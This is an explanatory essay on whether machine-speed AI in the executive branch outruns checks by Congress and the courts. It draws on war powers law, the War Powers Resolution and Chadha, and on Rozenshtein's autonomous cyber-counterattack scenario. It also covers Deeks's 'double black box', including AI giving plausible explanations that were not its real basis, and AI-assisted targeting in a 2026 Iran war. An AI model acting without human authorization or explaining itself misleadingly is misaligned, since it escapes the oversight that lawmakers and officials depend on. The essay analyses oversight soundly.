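# AI Decision Speed and the Checks of Congress and the Courts

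## How Congress and the courts check a president, and how long it takes

Artificial intelligence can sense, decide and act at machine speed, usually within milliseconds to a few minutes, which is too fast for a person to intervene. The U.S. executive branch, including the armed forces, increasingly acts through such systems. Some legal scholars argue that Congress and the courts will therefore always learn of the executive's strategic decisions after they have taken effect. A strategic decision is one that can start or widen a conflict or shift national power, rather than a single engagement in an operation already under way.

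Concern about the speed of presidential action predates AI. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 tried to bring Congress into decisions about war, but presidents of both parties have mostly acted first and reported later. To judge what AI changes, we need to know which powers Congress and the courts hold and how long each takes to use.

A check before the act is a power that Congress or a court must use before the executive may lawfully proceed. A declaration of war is the clearest example. A check after the act is a power they can use once the executive has acted. Congress can cut off money, order a withdrawal or investigate, and a court can strike the action down. The value of a later check depends on whether anyone can still reverse the effects. For example, a government can refund an unlawful tariff but can't undo a missile strike. The point of no return is the moment after which no vote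 or judgment can reverse what happened.

### Who may start a war

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and fund armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both. The clauses, reproduced in Justia's *Declaration of War*, also forbid Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The founders departed from British practice, in which the monarch alone made war and Parliament controlled much of the money.

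The delegates who wrote the Constitution debated whether Congress could act quickly enough in war. Their first full draft, in August 1787, gave Congress the power to "make war". According to James Madison's notes, reprinted in the National Park Service's *War Powers of Congress* (2015), Charles Pinckney of South Carolina objected that the legislature was too slow and would meet only once a year. He preferred to give the power to the Senate alone, while Pierce Butler, also of South Carolina, preferred to give it to the president. Madison and Elbridge Gerry then moved to replace "make" with "declare", which would leave the executive free "to repel sudden attacks".

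Almost none of the delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a president to have more war power than defense required. Roger Sherman thought a president should be able to repel a war but not start one. George Mason favored "clogging rather than facilitating war", and Oliver Ellsworth thought it should be easier to get out of a war than into one. On the second vote, the delegates agreed by eight states to one to change Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war (Congressional Research Service, *The Declare War Clause, Part 2*, 2024). They had heard the complaint that Congress was slow, and they responded by letting the president defend the country without waiting for Congress to act.

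The oldest dispute in this field is over how wide that exception is. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that the early record supports a narrow one. Thomas Jefferson, fighting Tripoli in 1801, told Congress that he could not go "beyond the line of defense" without its approval. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court ruled against a navy captain who had seized a ship on the president's orders but outside the limits of a statute. In the *Prize Cases*, however, the Court voted five to four to uphold the blockade that Abraham Lincoln had imposed on the Confederacy while Congress was out of session. Ruhl reads that ruling as applying only to insurrection and invasion. A rival reading, prominent since the Korean War, makes the president's exception much wider.

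### Hamilton on speed

The classic case for a fast executive appeared seven months after the debate over "make" and "declare". In *The Federalist 70* (1788), a newspaper essay written to win New York's support for the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that one person should hold the executive power, rather than several sharing it. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to a single person and diminish as the number of people grows. He thought these qualities mattered most in the conduct of war.

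Hamilton also defended slowness in the same essay. He wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties promote deliberation and restrain the majority, though they sometimes block good plans. He wanted the legislature to take its time making decisions and the executive to carry them out quickly. He did not claim in the essay that the president had the power to begin a war. Madison had told the convention that a president would gain so much power from war that he might be tempted to obstruct a peace.

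Hamilton also wanted a single president because one person is easier to watch than several. When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to censure or punish. This matters for every check that comes after a president has acted.

### The War Powers Resolution, section by section

By 1973 many members of Congress believed that presidents had carried the war in Vietnam into Laos and Cambodia without valid authorization. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution (1973) over Richard Nixon's veto. Its purpose, stated in Section 2, is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president governs any entry into hostilities. The section recognizes three grounds for a president to send forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its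 armed forces.

Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". The House committee that drafted the provision explained that consulting meant asking members for advice while a decision was still pending, not merely informing them. This is the statute's only procedural duty that applies before the president acts, and the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) points out that a president who skips it faces no automatic consequence.

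Section 4 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, without a declaration of war. The same applies when combat-equipped forces enter a foreign country, or when the president substantially enlarges a combat force already there. The report must give the reasons, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. Even if the president complies fully, Congress may first hear of a strike two days after it if prior consultation was impossible.

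Only the report on actual or imminent hostilities starts the clock in section 5, and the statute does not define "hostilities." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the House report of the time gave the word a broad meaning that included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but armed conflict was a clear and present danger.

The president must end the operation within 60 days of the day the report arrives or the day it was due, whichever comes first, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the force, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. Congress designed this limit so that a war would end if Congress did nothing. The president may add up to 30 days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw. Without one of those exceptions,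 the operation can lawfully last at most 92 days from the first shot.

Under Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution, the Resolution gives the president no authority he did not already have, so the 60-day clock does not itself permit 60 days of war, though people often read it that way. Section 8 also bars anyone from inferring permission for a war from a spending bill unless the bill expressly grants it. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, described the clock as a backstop for cases where a president has already failed to seek authorization.

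Section 5 also let Congress act sooner by ordering the forces out at any time through a concurrent resolution. Both houses pass this kind of measure, but it does not go to the president for signature or veto, as a bill or joint resolution does. Congress wrote fast-track timetables so that neither a committee chairman nor a filibustering minority could block either kind of resolution. The last row of the table shows a later addition, from 1983.

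| Measure | House timetable | Senate timetable | Can the president veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution authorizing the force | Committee reports at least 24 days before the 60 days expire; vote within 3 days | Same if it acts first; the second chamber's committee has until 14 days before expiry | Yes |
| Concurrent resolution ordering removal | 15 days in committee, vote within 3 days | 15 days in committee, vote within 3 days | No |
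| Joint resolution ordering removal | No fast track | 10 days in committee, then up to 10 hours of debate | Yes |

Under the statutory deadlines, a concurrent resolution can take 36 days to clear both houses, and about 12 more if their texts differ. A willing majority can act sooner. Each house also controls its own rules, so an unwilling majority can avoid the deadlines. At the start of 2025, the House decided that days it designates as "district work periods" would not count toward the deadlines for concurrent resolutions.

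### Chadha and the two-thirds problem

An immigration case removed the concurrent resolution as a check on the president. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a citizen of Kenya, had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service suspended his deportation. The governing statute let either house of Congress reverse such a suspension on its own, and the House did so in 1975. In June 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* held that this was unconstitutional because Congress may change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who can veto it. The majority accepted that the shortcut was useful, but wrote that "convenience and efficiency are not the primary objectives" of democratic government.

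A concurrent resolution under the War Powers Resolution passes both houses but does not go to the president, so it fails half of that test. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions and wanted the Court to leave war powers for a later case. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but also thought the Court had gone further than necessary, and he named the War Powers Resolution among the laws at stake.

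No court has ever ruled on the provision. Anderson (2026) reports in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that some scholars think *Chadha* may not reach it, though most lawyers assume it does. A court could distinguish the two because in *Chadha* Congress was taking back a power it had lent to the attorney general, whereas the Resolution concerns wars Congress has not authorized. In June 2026, both houses passed such a concurrent resolution for the first time, against the war in Iran. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the Senate vote was 50 to 48 and that the White House dismissed the measure as having "no significance". Legal experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that its force remained unsettled.

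Congress had responded to *Chadha* within months by creating the fast track for joint resolutions in the Senate. That solved the constitutional problem but created a political one, because a president who has started a war will presumably veto an order to end it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override. According to Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026), both houses must therefore vote twice to stop something they never approved.

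A president who asks Congress to authorize a war needs a majority in both houses, but one who starts the war first and defies the 60-day limit needs only enough allies to sustain a veto. That takes 34 senators or 146 representatives if every seat is filled and every member votes. Ellsworth wanted wars to be easier to leave than to enter, but it is now harder for Congress to end a war than to authorize one. Both houses have twice passed a joint resolution to remove US forces from hostilities, in 2019 over Yemen and in 2020 over Iran. Donald Trump vetoed both, and Jacobson (2026), in *The war powers resolution on the Iran war*, notes that no war powers resolution has ever survived a veto.

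Congress can partly get around a veto through its control of money. A president can veto a bill that cuts off funds, but cannot spend money that Congress declines to appropriate, and a long war usually needs additional funding. Congress can also attach limits to a bill the president needs, as it did in 1973 to restrict funds for the bombing of Cambodia. After the Yemen veto, the same coalition put limits on some American activities there into later defense bills, which Trump accepted because he wanted the rest of what was in them, as Anderson recounts. Both methods can work against a long war but are of little use against an operation that ends in a night.

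### How fast Congress has moved

Congress's quickest response to an attack came in December 1941. Franklin Roosevelt addressed a joint session at 12:30 p.m. on December 8, the day after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. The Senate voted 82 to 0 for war and the House 388 to 1. Both had finished 33 minutes after Roosevelt appeared before them, according to United Press' *America at war! (1941– ) (Part 1)*. Roosevelt signed the declaration at 4:10 p.m. According to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, that was 28 hours after the first Japanese planes appeared on radar in Hawaii.

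Congress acted more slowly after the September 11 attacks, though still quickly. On September 14, 2001, it passed an authorization to use force against those behind them, and George W. Bush signed it on September 18. The law names no enemy and sets no end date, and it remains in force. Congress has authorized force by statute four times since 1973. It has typically moved faster than the Resolution's deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has never needed the full fast-track procedure.

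In all of these cases Congress agreed to the use of force. It has taken far longer when it has tried to stop a president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the Senate first passed a joint resolution under the 1983 fast track on December 13, 2018. The resolution concerned Yemen, where American support for the Saudi campaign had begun in 2015. Part of the delay came from the difficulty of finding a majority, which no procedural reform would have solved.

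Ordinary legislation takes months, and in the Senate it typically needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A House member introduced the War Powers Resolution, for example, in May 1973. The copy that the U.S. Congress (1973) sent to Nixon bears a White House stamp of October 12, and Congress overrode his veto on November 7, 26 days later. Congress usually puts limits that a president would otherwise veto into the annual defense bill, which is often late. Trump signed the bill for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, eleven weeks into the year it covered. It repealed the Iraq war authorizations of 1991 and 2002, according to PolicyRisk (2026), 23 years after Congress passed the second.

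Courts can be even slower than Congress because they must wait for someone with a legal injury to sue, and they often decline to hear disputes about war. The Supreme Court did not rule on Lincoln's April 1861 blockade until March 1863. Chadha waited more than seven years for a ruling on the House's vote against him. Justice Powell noted that Congress had held the report on his case for about a year and a half before that vote. The House acted three days before its deadline, on a resolution that had not been distributed to its members.

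## The argument that machine speed leaves the other branches permanently behind

Until recently the executive, like Congress and the courts, depended on people, who need hours or days to gather information, agree on a plan and carry it out. AI could free it from that limit while the other two branches keep their old pace. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and Alan Rozenshtein have done much to develop this argument. Rozenshtein is on leave from the University of Minnesota and works at the AI company Anthropic, according to LawAI, a research institute with which he is affiliated. Neither scholar sets out the whole argument step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

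1. The executive will make or carry out strategic decisions at machine speed.
2. No step in those decisions requires Congress or a court to act.
3. Neither Congress nor the courts can shorten their procedures enough to matter.
4. Nobody can undo the results, and each action becomes a precedent for the next.
5. Congress and the courts will therefore always act after the fact.

The next section checks the claim about machine speed against systems the government already uses. The section on orders given in advance covers whether Congress and the courts have any part in what a machine does. The history of the War Powers Resolution and the Iran war of 2026 show whether Congress could move faster if it wanted to, and the proposals near the end aim to speed it up. The section on the courts covers when a late ruling can still undo what a president has done. Executive decisions about frontier AI,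 meaning the most capable models, take days or weeks. If Congress acts too late on those as well, machine speed can't be the main reason it falls behind.

### Rozenshtein's cyber scenario

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo in October 2025, Rozenshtein (2025) described five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. One is the use of fast, secret AI systems in national security. He illustrated it with an imaginary clash between a foreign military and U.S. Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in computer networks.

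| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:47 a.m. | A foreign military AI probes the systems that control the East Coast's electrical grid. |
| 30 milliseconds later | Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and calculates a 99.7 percent probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. |
| Less than a second after that | The AI rules out monitoring, probing back and blocking. It launches malware against the foreign military's command systems, under rules that officials approved in advance. |
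| 3:50 a.m. | The foreign military has lost its air defenses and some of its communications, and its country's power grids are unstable. |
| 3:51 a.m. | A Cyber Command officer learns that the operation is over. |
| 7:30 a.m. | The president hears about it in a breakfast briefing. |
| Later that day | Congressional leaders find out when CNN breaks the story. |

Rozenshtein argues that every operation of this kind would end before anyone could oversee it, "establishing precedent for the next". By the time Congress or a court responded, the strategic facts would have changed.

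The president in this story also learns of a serious military operation late, almost four hours after it began, and she had no part in it. When Hamilton argued for a single executive, he assumed that a person would decide, but no person decided anything that morning. Officials had made the human decision earlier, when they approved the rules.

Those rules also affect how likely the scenario is. Someone would have to let a machine respond to reconnaissance alone by attacking a foreign country's air defenses, and the technology doesn't force a government to do that. Deeks (2020) notes in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that designers and operators set such a system's limits. She thought it far from clear that the United States would use one without keeping meaningful control.

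Rozenshtein said his argument was forward-looking but not speculative, because today's tools or those of the next few years could do everything he described. The executive branch has been slower to adopt these tools. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter acknowledged in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

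The argument also extends to the courts. A judge can order the government to stop an unlawful action, but only if someone asks in time. If AI systems act quickly and all at once, people may have to seek a remedy afterwards. Such remedies are harder to win, especially against the federal government, and may not repair the harm.

### What legislatures could lose

Deeks examined the military side of the problem five years before Rozenshtein's lecture, for other democracies as well as the United States. She argued that autonomous cyber systems, which can act without continuing instructions from an operator, would deprive legislatures of information, the chance to give their views in time, and meaningful oversight afterwards.

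Lawmakers may not know that a system exists, because spending laws don't always describe weapons in detail. Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations before the White House showed it to members in 2020. Officials can also misunderstand their own systems. In 2013 the director of national intelligence disclosed that the government had unintentionally misdescribed a phone-records program to the court that oversaw it. One cause was that different parts of the National Security Agency didn't share an understanding of how the technology worked.

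Congress's ability to give its views in time depends on law as well as speed. The executive branch holds that it needs Congress's advance approval only for operations large enough to be a "war" in the constitutional sense. Deeks expects that cyber operations will almost never qualify, because they put so few American troops at risk.

In 2018, however, Congress did act in advance by allowing the military to "disrupt, defeat, and deter" cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks points out that this law may restrain autonomous systems as well as permit them, because officials must first determine which country is attacking. A machine that strikes back at an unidentified attacker would have trouble meeting that condition, although a president might still claim authority under the Constitution.

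Deeks also distinguishes between tools according to where they act. Software that only blocks intruders on American networks raises few questions for Congress, because presidents may repel attacks without asking. Software that enters foreign networks is more likely to start a conflict, and once the military deploys it, Congress has no opportunity to discuss a particular operation before it happens. Congress can still act before deployment, and Deeks urges legislatures to set limits then. The claim that no step requires the other branches is weakest here, because it describes current law and practice, which Congress can change.

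A cyber operation is harder to oversee afterward than a bombing. Journalists have no battlefield to visit, so members of Congress depend heavily on the executive's account. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from computer records and then explain it to people who are not engineers.

Existing law requires the military to tell the defense committees within 48 hours about certain cyber operations outside areas where the country is already fighting. The duty applies if the operation has a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects. The counterattack in Rozenshtein's scenario would almost certainly qualify, but the military would still have had more than a day left to report it when CNN broke the story. Deeks warns that two countries could escalate a conflict considerably within those 48 hours.

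How much this matters depends on whether cyber clashes escalate, and scholars disagree about that. Skeptics point out that little such escalation has occurred. One possible reason is that a country that wants to retaliate often lacks a tool or a known weakness to exploit at that moment.

Deeks replies that autonomous systems could weaken these restraints. They might find a way into an enemy's network faster than people can, and their operators would find it harder to signal their intentions. Two systems might also interact in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes. These effects are still predictions. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports that Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon that one can "imagine" a clash of cyber tools growing into a full conflict "almost accidentally".

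Speed may help Congress in one respect. Deeks describes sending troops as a one-way ratchet, because members who vote to withdraw them can look unpatriotic or weak. Members face less political risk in condemning an operation that is already over or that involves few troops abroad, so Congress could find it easier to criticize a three-minute cyberattack than a three-month war, though its criticism would not undo the damage.

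### The double black box

Deeks later named the combination of secrecy and opaque technology the "double black box" in her 2025 book. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss how it works in a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box*.

The outer box is national security secrecy. The government hides its intelligence and technology from adversaries, which means hiding them from the public and often from Congress. Secrecy also applies within the government, where most officials see only what they need for their own work. A government lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing about a counterterrorism operation.

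The inner box is the AI system. Even its designers have difficulty tracing how it gets from data to a recommendation. A committee might get past the secrecy and summon the responsible official to ask why the system chose one target over another, but learn that nobody is sure. Deeks contrasts this with questioning a Treasury secretary, whom members can press repeatedly until they have some idea of the truth. An AI system can also produce a plausible explanation that was not the real basis for its choice. Rozenshtein objected that people do this as well, often without knowing it.

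Deeks expects better methods of explaining AI to help only partly, because they leave the secrecy in place. She also thinks Congress has some indirect influence over the inner box. If committees regularly ask for explanations, officials have a reason to buy systems that can provide them. Congress can also judge a system by its results. If it learns that a targeting system has hit a village by mistake, it can withhold money until the system becomes more accurate, even if it doesn't know what caused the error.

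Members can use that power only if they know that AI was involved. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) notes that Congress may not learn whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian harm or whether analysts used AI to write a key intelligence report. It might therefore not know which incidents to investigate.

### Late and too late

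Congress can be late without being too late. The difference depends on three lengths of time, and a simple inequality shows how they fit together. It is only an illustration and does not come from Deeks or Rozenshtein. A later check can still correct an action if:

**discovery time + response time < time to the point of no return**

Discovery time runs from the action until Congress or a court learns of it. Response time runs from that point until the resulting decision takes effect. The time on the right also starts with the action.

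Suppose that in Rozenshtein's scenario CNN breaks the story after 12 hours and Congress then takes the full 36 days to pass a concurrent resolution. The malware will have done its damage in the first three minutes. Even if Congress had known at once and acted in 33 minutes, as it did in December 1941, it would have been half an hour too late.

For short operations, machine speed takes control away from people within the executive more than from Congress. A ten-hour air raid is already over before Congress can vote, so cutting it to three minutes makes no difference to Congress. The president, the commanders and the lawyers could have called off the longer raid, but three minutes leaves them little time to do so. The War Powers Resolution's 48-hour reporting deadline is 960 times as long as three minutes, and its 60-day limit is 28,800 times as long, but these ratios make machine speed look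 more important than it is.

The point of no return may also come well after the operation ends. Engineers can restore a disabled network, so the harm may not become permanent until someone dies because of the outage. If the damage is repairable and the other country waits a week before retaliating, American leaders have a week to prevent a war.

Congress has more time to intervene in longer conflicts. Suppose a president starts a 90-day bombing campaign and reports it after two days, and Congress orders an end to it 36 days later. If the president obeys, the bombing stops on day 38 and Congress has prevented the last 52 days of it, though it acted too late to stop the first strikes.

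Rozenshtein's lecture also includes a slower emergency scenario, in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack power, water or financial systems and the president invokes emergency powers within hours. AI systems then begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance continues. Congress or a court would be late here too. Months afterwards, either could still order the government to stop the surveillance, but could not fully undo what officials had already done with the information.

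Congress might likewise miss every one of a series of fast operations and still shut down the system responsible. The claim that the other branches will always be behind therefore depends heavily on precedent. A precedent has force only if lawyers and politicians accept one operation as a justification for the next, and they can do that however long the operation took.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation recorded in December 2025, Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein's prediction that AI would give presidents much closer control of the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein accepted a more modest version, saying he was happy to call AI the next advance in information technology after inventions such as the telegraph, and a difference in degree rather than in kind. If the same is true of speed, AI makes an old problem worse but does not permanently shut out Congress and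 the courts.

It is an open question whether Congress and the courts can speed up. *Time and the Separation of Powers* (Scheuerman 2024) examines the assumptions about time that underlie the division of government into branches. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether AI could change the timing. They suggest research into systems that would update congressional committees in real time, help members negotiate and draft laws, or comply automatically with court orders. Automatic updates could cut discovery time to seconds. Response time would be harder to shorten, because a bill still needs majority support even if software drafts it quickly.

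### Other causes of delay

Machine speed is only one possible reason for Congress and the courts to act too late. Secrecy, opacity, the number of decisions and a lack of political will could each have the same effect, even if the executive took weeks to decide.

Secrecy delays the other branches in discovering what the executive has done, even when people rather than machines make the decisions. In September 2011 Barack Obama ordered the drone strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda cleric, in Yemen. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, recounts that members of the House Judiciary Committee asked for the legal memos behind the policy. The committee's senior Democrat said at a 2013 hearing that the administration had refused to provide them.

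The opacity of an AI system mostly lengthens the time the other branches take to respond. A congressional committee may learn of an operation the day it happens but still need months to work out why the system acted as it did. It would have the same difficulty if the system had taken a month to make its recommendation.

The number of AI-assisted decisions is a separate problem from their speed, because even slow decisions could overwhelm a committee if there were enough of them. Patel points out that laws requiring the executive to notify Congress assume there is a distinct event to report. An AI system that supports commanders in battle may run continuously and contribute to many decisions, and Congress would have to choose which ones it wanted to hear about.

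Ravert adds that the military and intelligence committees split the oversight of drone strikes and cyber operations and don't always share information, an obstacle that has little to do with speed.

An early warning changes nothing if most members of Congress support the president or don't want to take a position, because Congress may then never respond. Posner and Vermeule made a related argument, without reference to AI, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). They wrote that when frightened voters demand quick action in a serious crisis, legislators and judges, who know how little they understand, have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive".

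Their examples are the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Congress moved quickly both times to give the executive large new powers, but it changed the administration's proposals, and the House at first rejected the bank rescue. The courts stayed quiet about counterterrorism until 2004. They ruled against the Bush administration in major cases in 2006 and 2008, after the sense of danger had faded and the president had become less popular. Even then, the Supreme Court did not order the release of any detainee.

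Both parties regard China as a rival that the United States must beat in AI, and Deeks conceded in her interview with Rozenshtein that Congress may choose not to act if China seems to be pulling ahead. Rozenshtein is just as doubtful that his own proposals will become law, because a president could veto them and he thinks both parties want presidential power when they hold the White House.

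## Which government decisions already run at machine speed

The argument begins with the claim that the executive will make or carry out strategic decisions at machine speed. The U.S. government already uses systems that work that fast, some of them decades old. They shoot down missiles, block intrusions into computer networks and help officers find targets, but few of these tasks involve a strategic choice.

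### Missile defense

Aegis, a combat system on Navy ships, tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and pairs each one with a weapon that could stop it. According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Aegis can go from detecting a target to engaging it in seconds, and human supervisors can override the pairing. Aegis has a human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it, rather than a human in the loop, who must approve each action.

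Some threats move too fast for even a human supervisor to intervene. Trophy, a system that protects armored vehicles, destroys incoming rocket-propelled grenades in milliseconds. In Ukraine, the Octopus interceptor drone finds and destroys Russian drones in flight without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that waiting for approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths. It notes that a 2023 Pentagon directive allows supervised systems of this kind for urgent defense.

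In these cases, the machine only calculates how to stop a weapon that someone else has already fired, so its choices are not strategic. The Constitution's drafters left presidents free to repel sudden attacks, so automating this defense takes no power from Congress.

A mistake could still have strategic effects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet. Its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to a policy paper by ARI. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take an extra step before firing. Days later, an officer ordered launchers to ready status in preparation, and the system automatically fired on a U.S. Navy jet. The officer either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

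Both aircraft belonged to the coalition, so neither mistake widened the war. The same error against a Russian or Chinese aircraft could start a crisis that nobody in Washington had chosen.

### Automated defense and attack in computer networks

Cyber defense is faster still. Deeks describes a Defense Department tool called Tutelage that inspects three million packets of data per second on an unclassified network to prevent attacks. No person could review its decisions one at a time, and they affect only the department's own computers.

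A cyber defense system that strikes back automatically could make a strategic decision. The National Security Agency reportedly developed, or at least tried to develop, software that would detect malicious traffic, stop the attack and launch a counterattack by itself. In 2017 a Pentagon innovation office signed a contract for Voltron, a project that uses AI to find flaws in software and then patch or exploit them. The contract described defensive uses, but the same tool could support an attack. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, people made the decision to attack, and the malicious program then spread and found its targets largely without further instructions.

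At least some of the technology for an automated counterattack therefore exists, but these examples don't show that any president has let software decide to attack another country. Deeks wrote in 2020 that fully autonomous offensive systems might be speculative. AI has become far more capable since then, so the main obstacle now is probably policy rather than engineering.

### How a cyber exchange could become a war

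In an accidental cyber war, each side could believe that it was only defending itself. Deeks identifies several ways in which automated systems could misjudge an attack or its source. Put together, they could produce a sequence like this:

1. Software that defends country A detects an intrusion and classifies it as the start of an attack. It can't reliably judge the intruder's intent, which governments consider before they call something an armed attack.
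2. The software strikes back at the computers from which the intrusion seems to come. The intruder, country B, has routed its operation through servers in country C, so the counterattack hits C.
3. Automated defenses in C detect what looks like an unprovoked attack by A and respond in kind.
4. The exchange spreads to more systems. Malware has less predictable effects than a missile, and one program disables air traffic control in C. Aircraft crash.
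5. C treats the deaths as an armed attack and claims the right to defend itself with military force.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, gave three examples of cyber operations that would count as a use of force: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. Deeks adds that a third country could stage an operation to make two rivals' systems fight each other.

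No official chooses steps 2 to 4 as they happen, but C's leaders must still decide whether to go to war, unless C has also automated its missiles and aircraft. They would decide under great pressure and might not know that a machine had started the exchange. But they could take hours or days, and A's leaders could use that time to explain the mistake.

The record up to 2020 supports those who doubt that cyber clashes escalate. Deeks found that very few known operations had caused enough damage to count as a use of force. Leaders often hesitate to respond to hostile operations, and some scholars consider espionage, sabotage and subversion the real dangers in cyberspace. Even Stuxnet, which physically damaged Iranian equipment, did not lead to war when it came to light in 2010.

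That record mostly covers exchanges in which people decided whether to respond. If their hesitation helped keep the peace, the record is a poor guide to what would happen with systems that respond immediately.

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock-trading algorithms can react to one another faster than people can intervene. For example, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 600 points in five minutes, bringing its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points. It regained most of the 600 points within the next 20 minutes.

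The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. A large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

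In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The selling program had followed its instructions, and its owner had not intended a market crash. Military systems could interact in a similar way, but the results would be harder to stop, reverse or investigate. The futures exchange could halt all of its trading at once, and no operator has that power over two opposing militaries. Exchanges and regulators also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a plane crash cannot be undone. Regulators had detailed records of the trading, whereas each government in a cyber clash would keep its own records secret.

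Those differences make a clash between military systems harder to stop and repair than a market crash. But a military clash is less likely to start, because a cyber weapon usually needs a particular flaw to exploit, while trading algorithms can act at any moment.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how the American military uses AI in a large bombing campaign. The military's main targeting software is Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how officers use it.

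Maven combines data from drones, satellites, intercepted signals and other sources. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East used 179 such sources. AI models recognize possible targets in the images and mark each with a yellow box. An officer selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike and check the damage in the same program. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

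Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and help them find patterns across thousands of detections. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, reports that these models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 (GZERO Media, 2026).

The averages in the table come from totals for the actual campaign reported by several sources, including CSIS, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

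| Period | Targets struck | Average time between targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Under 87 seconds | CSIS |
| A 96-hour period | 2,000 | 173 seconds | Just Security |
| February 28 to March 11 | More than 5,500 | About 3 minutes | DefenseScoop |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 4 minutes | Arms Control Association |

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. The figure for 96 hours comes from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said a government version of xAI's model Grok had contributed to the work. The filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

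None of these figures measures how long an officer spent on a target, because many teams work at the same time and planners can prepare targets long before a war begins. A shorter average doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a target in 87 seconds.

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises held before the war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war team of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and 20 people dividing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision.

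### "Humans make decisions"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee on April 30, 2026, that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, also said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He said that AI could shorten processes that once took hours or days to seconds.

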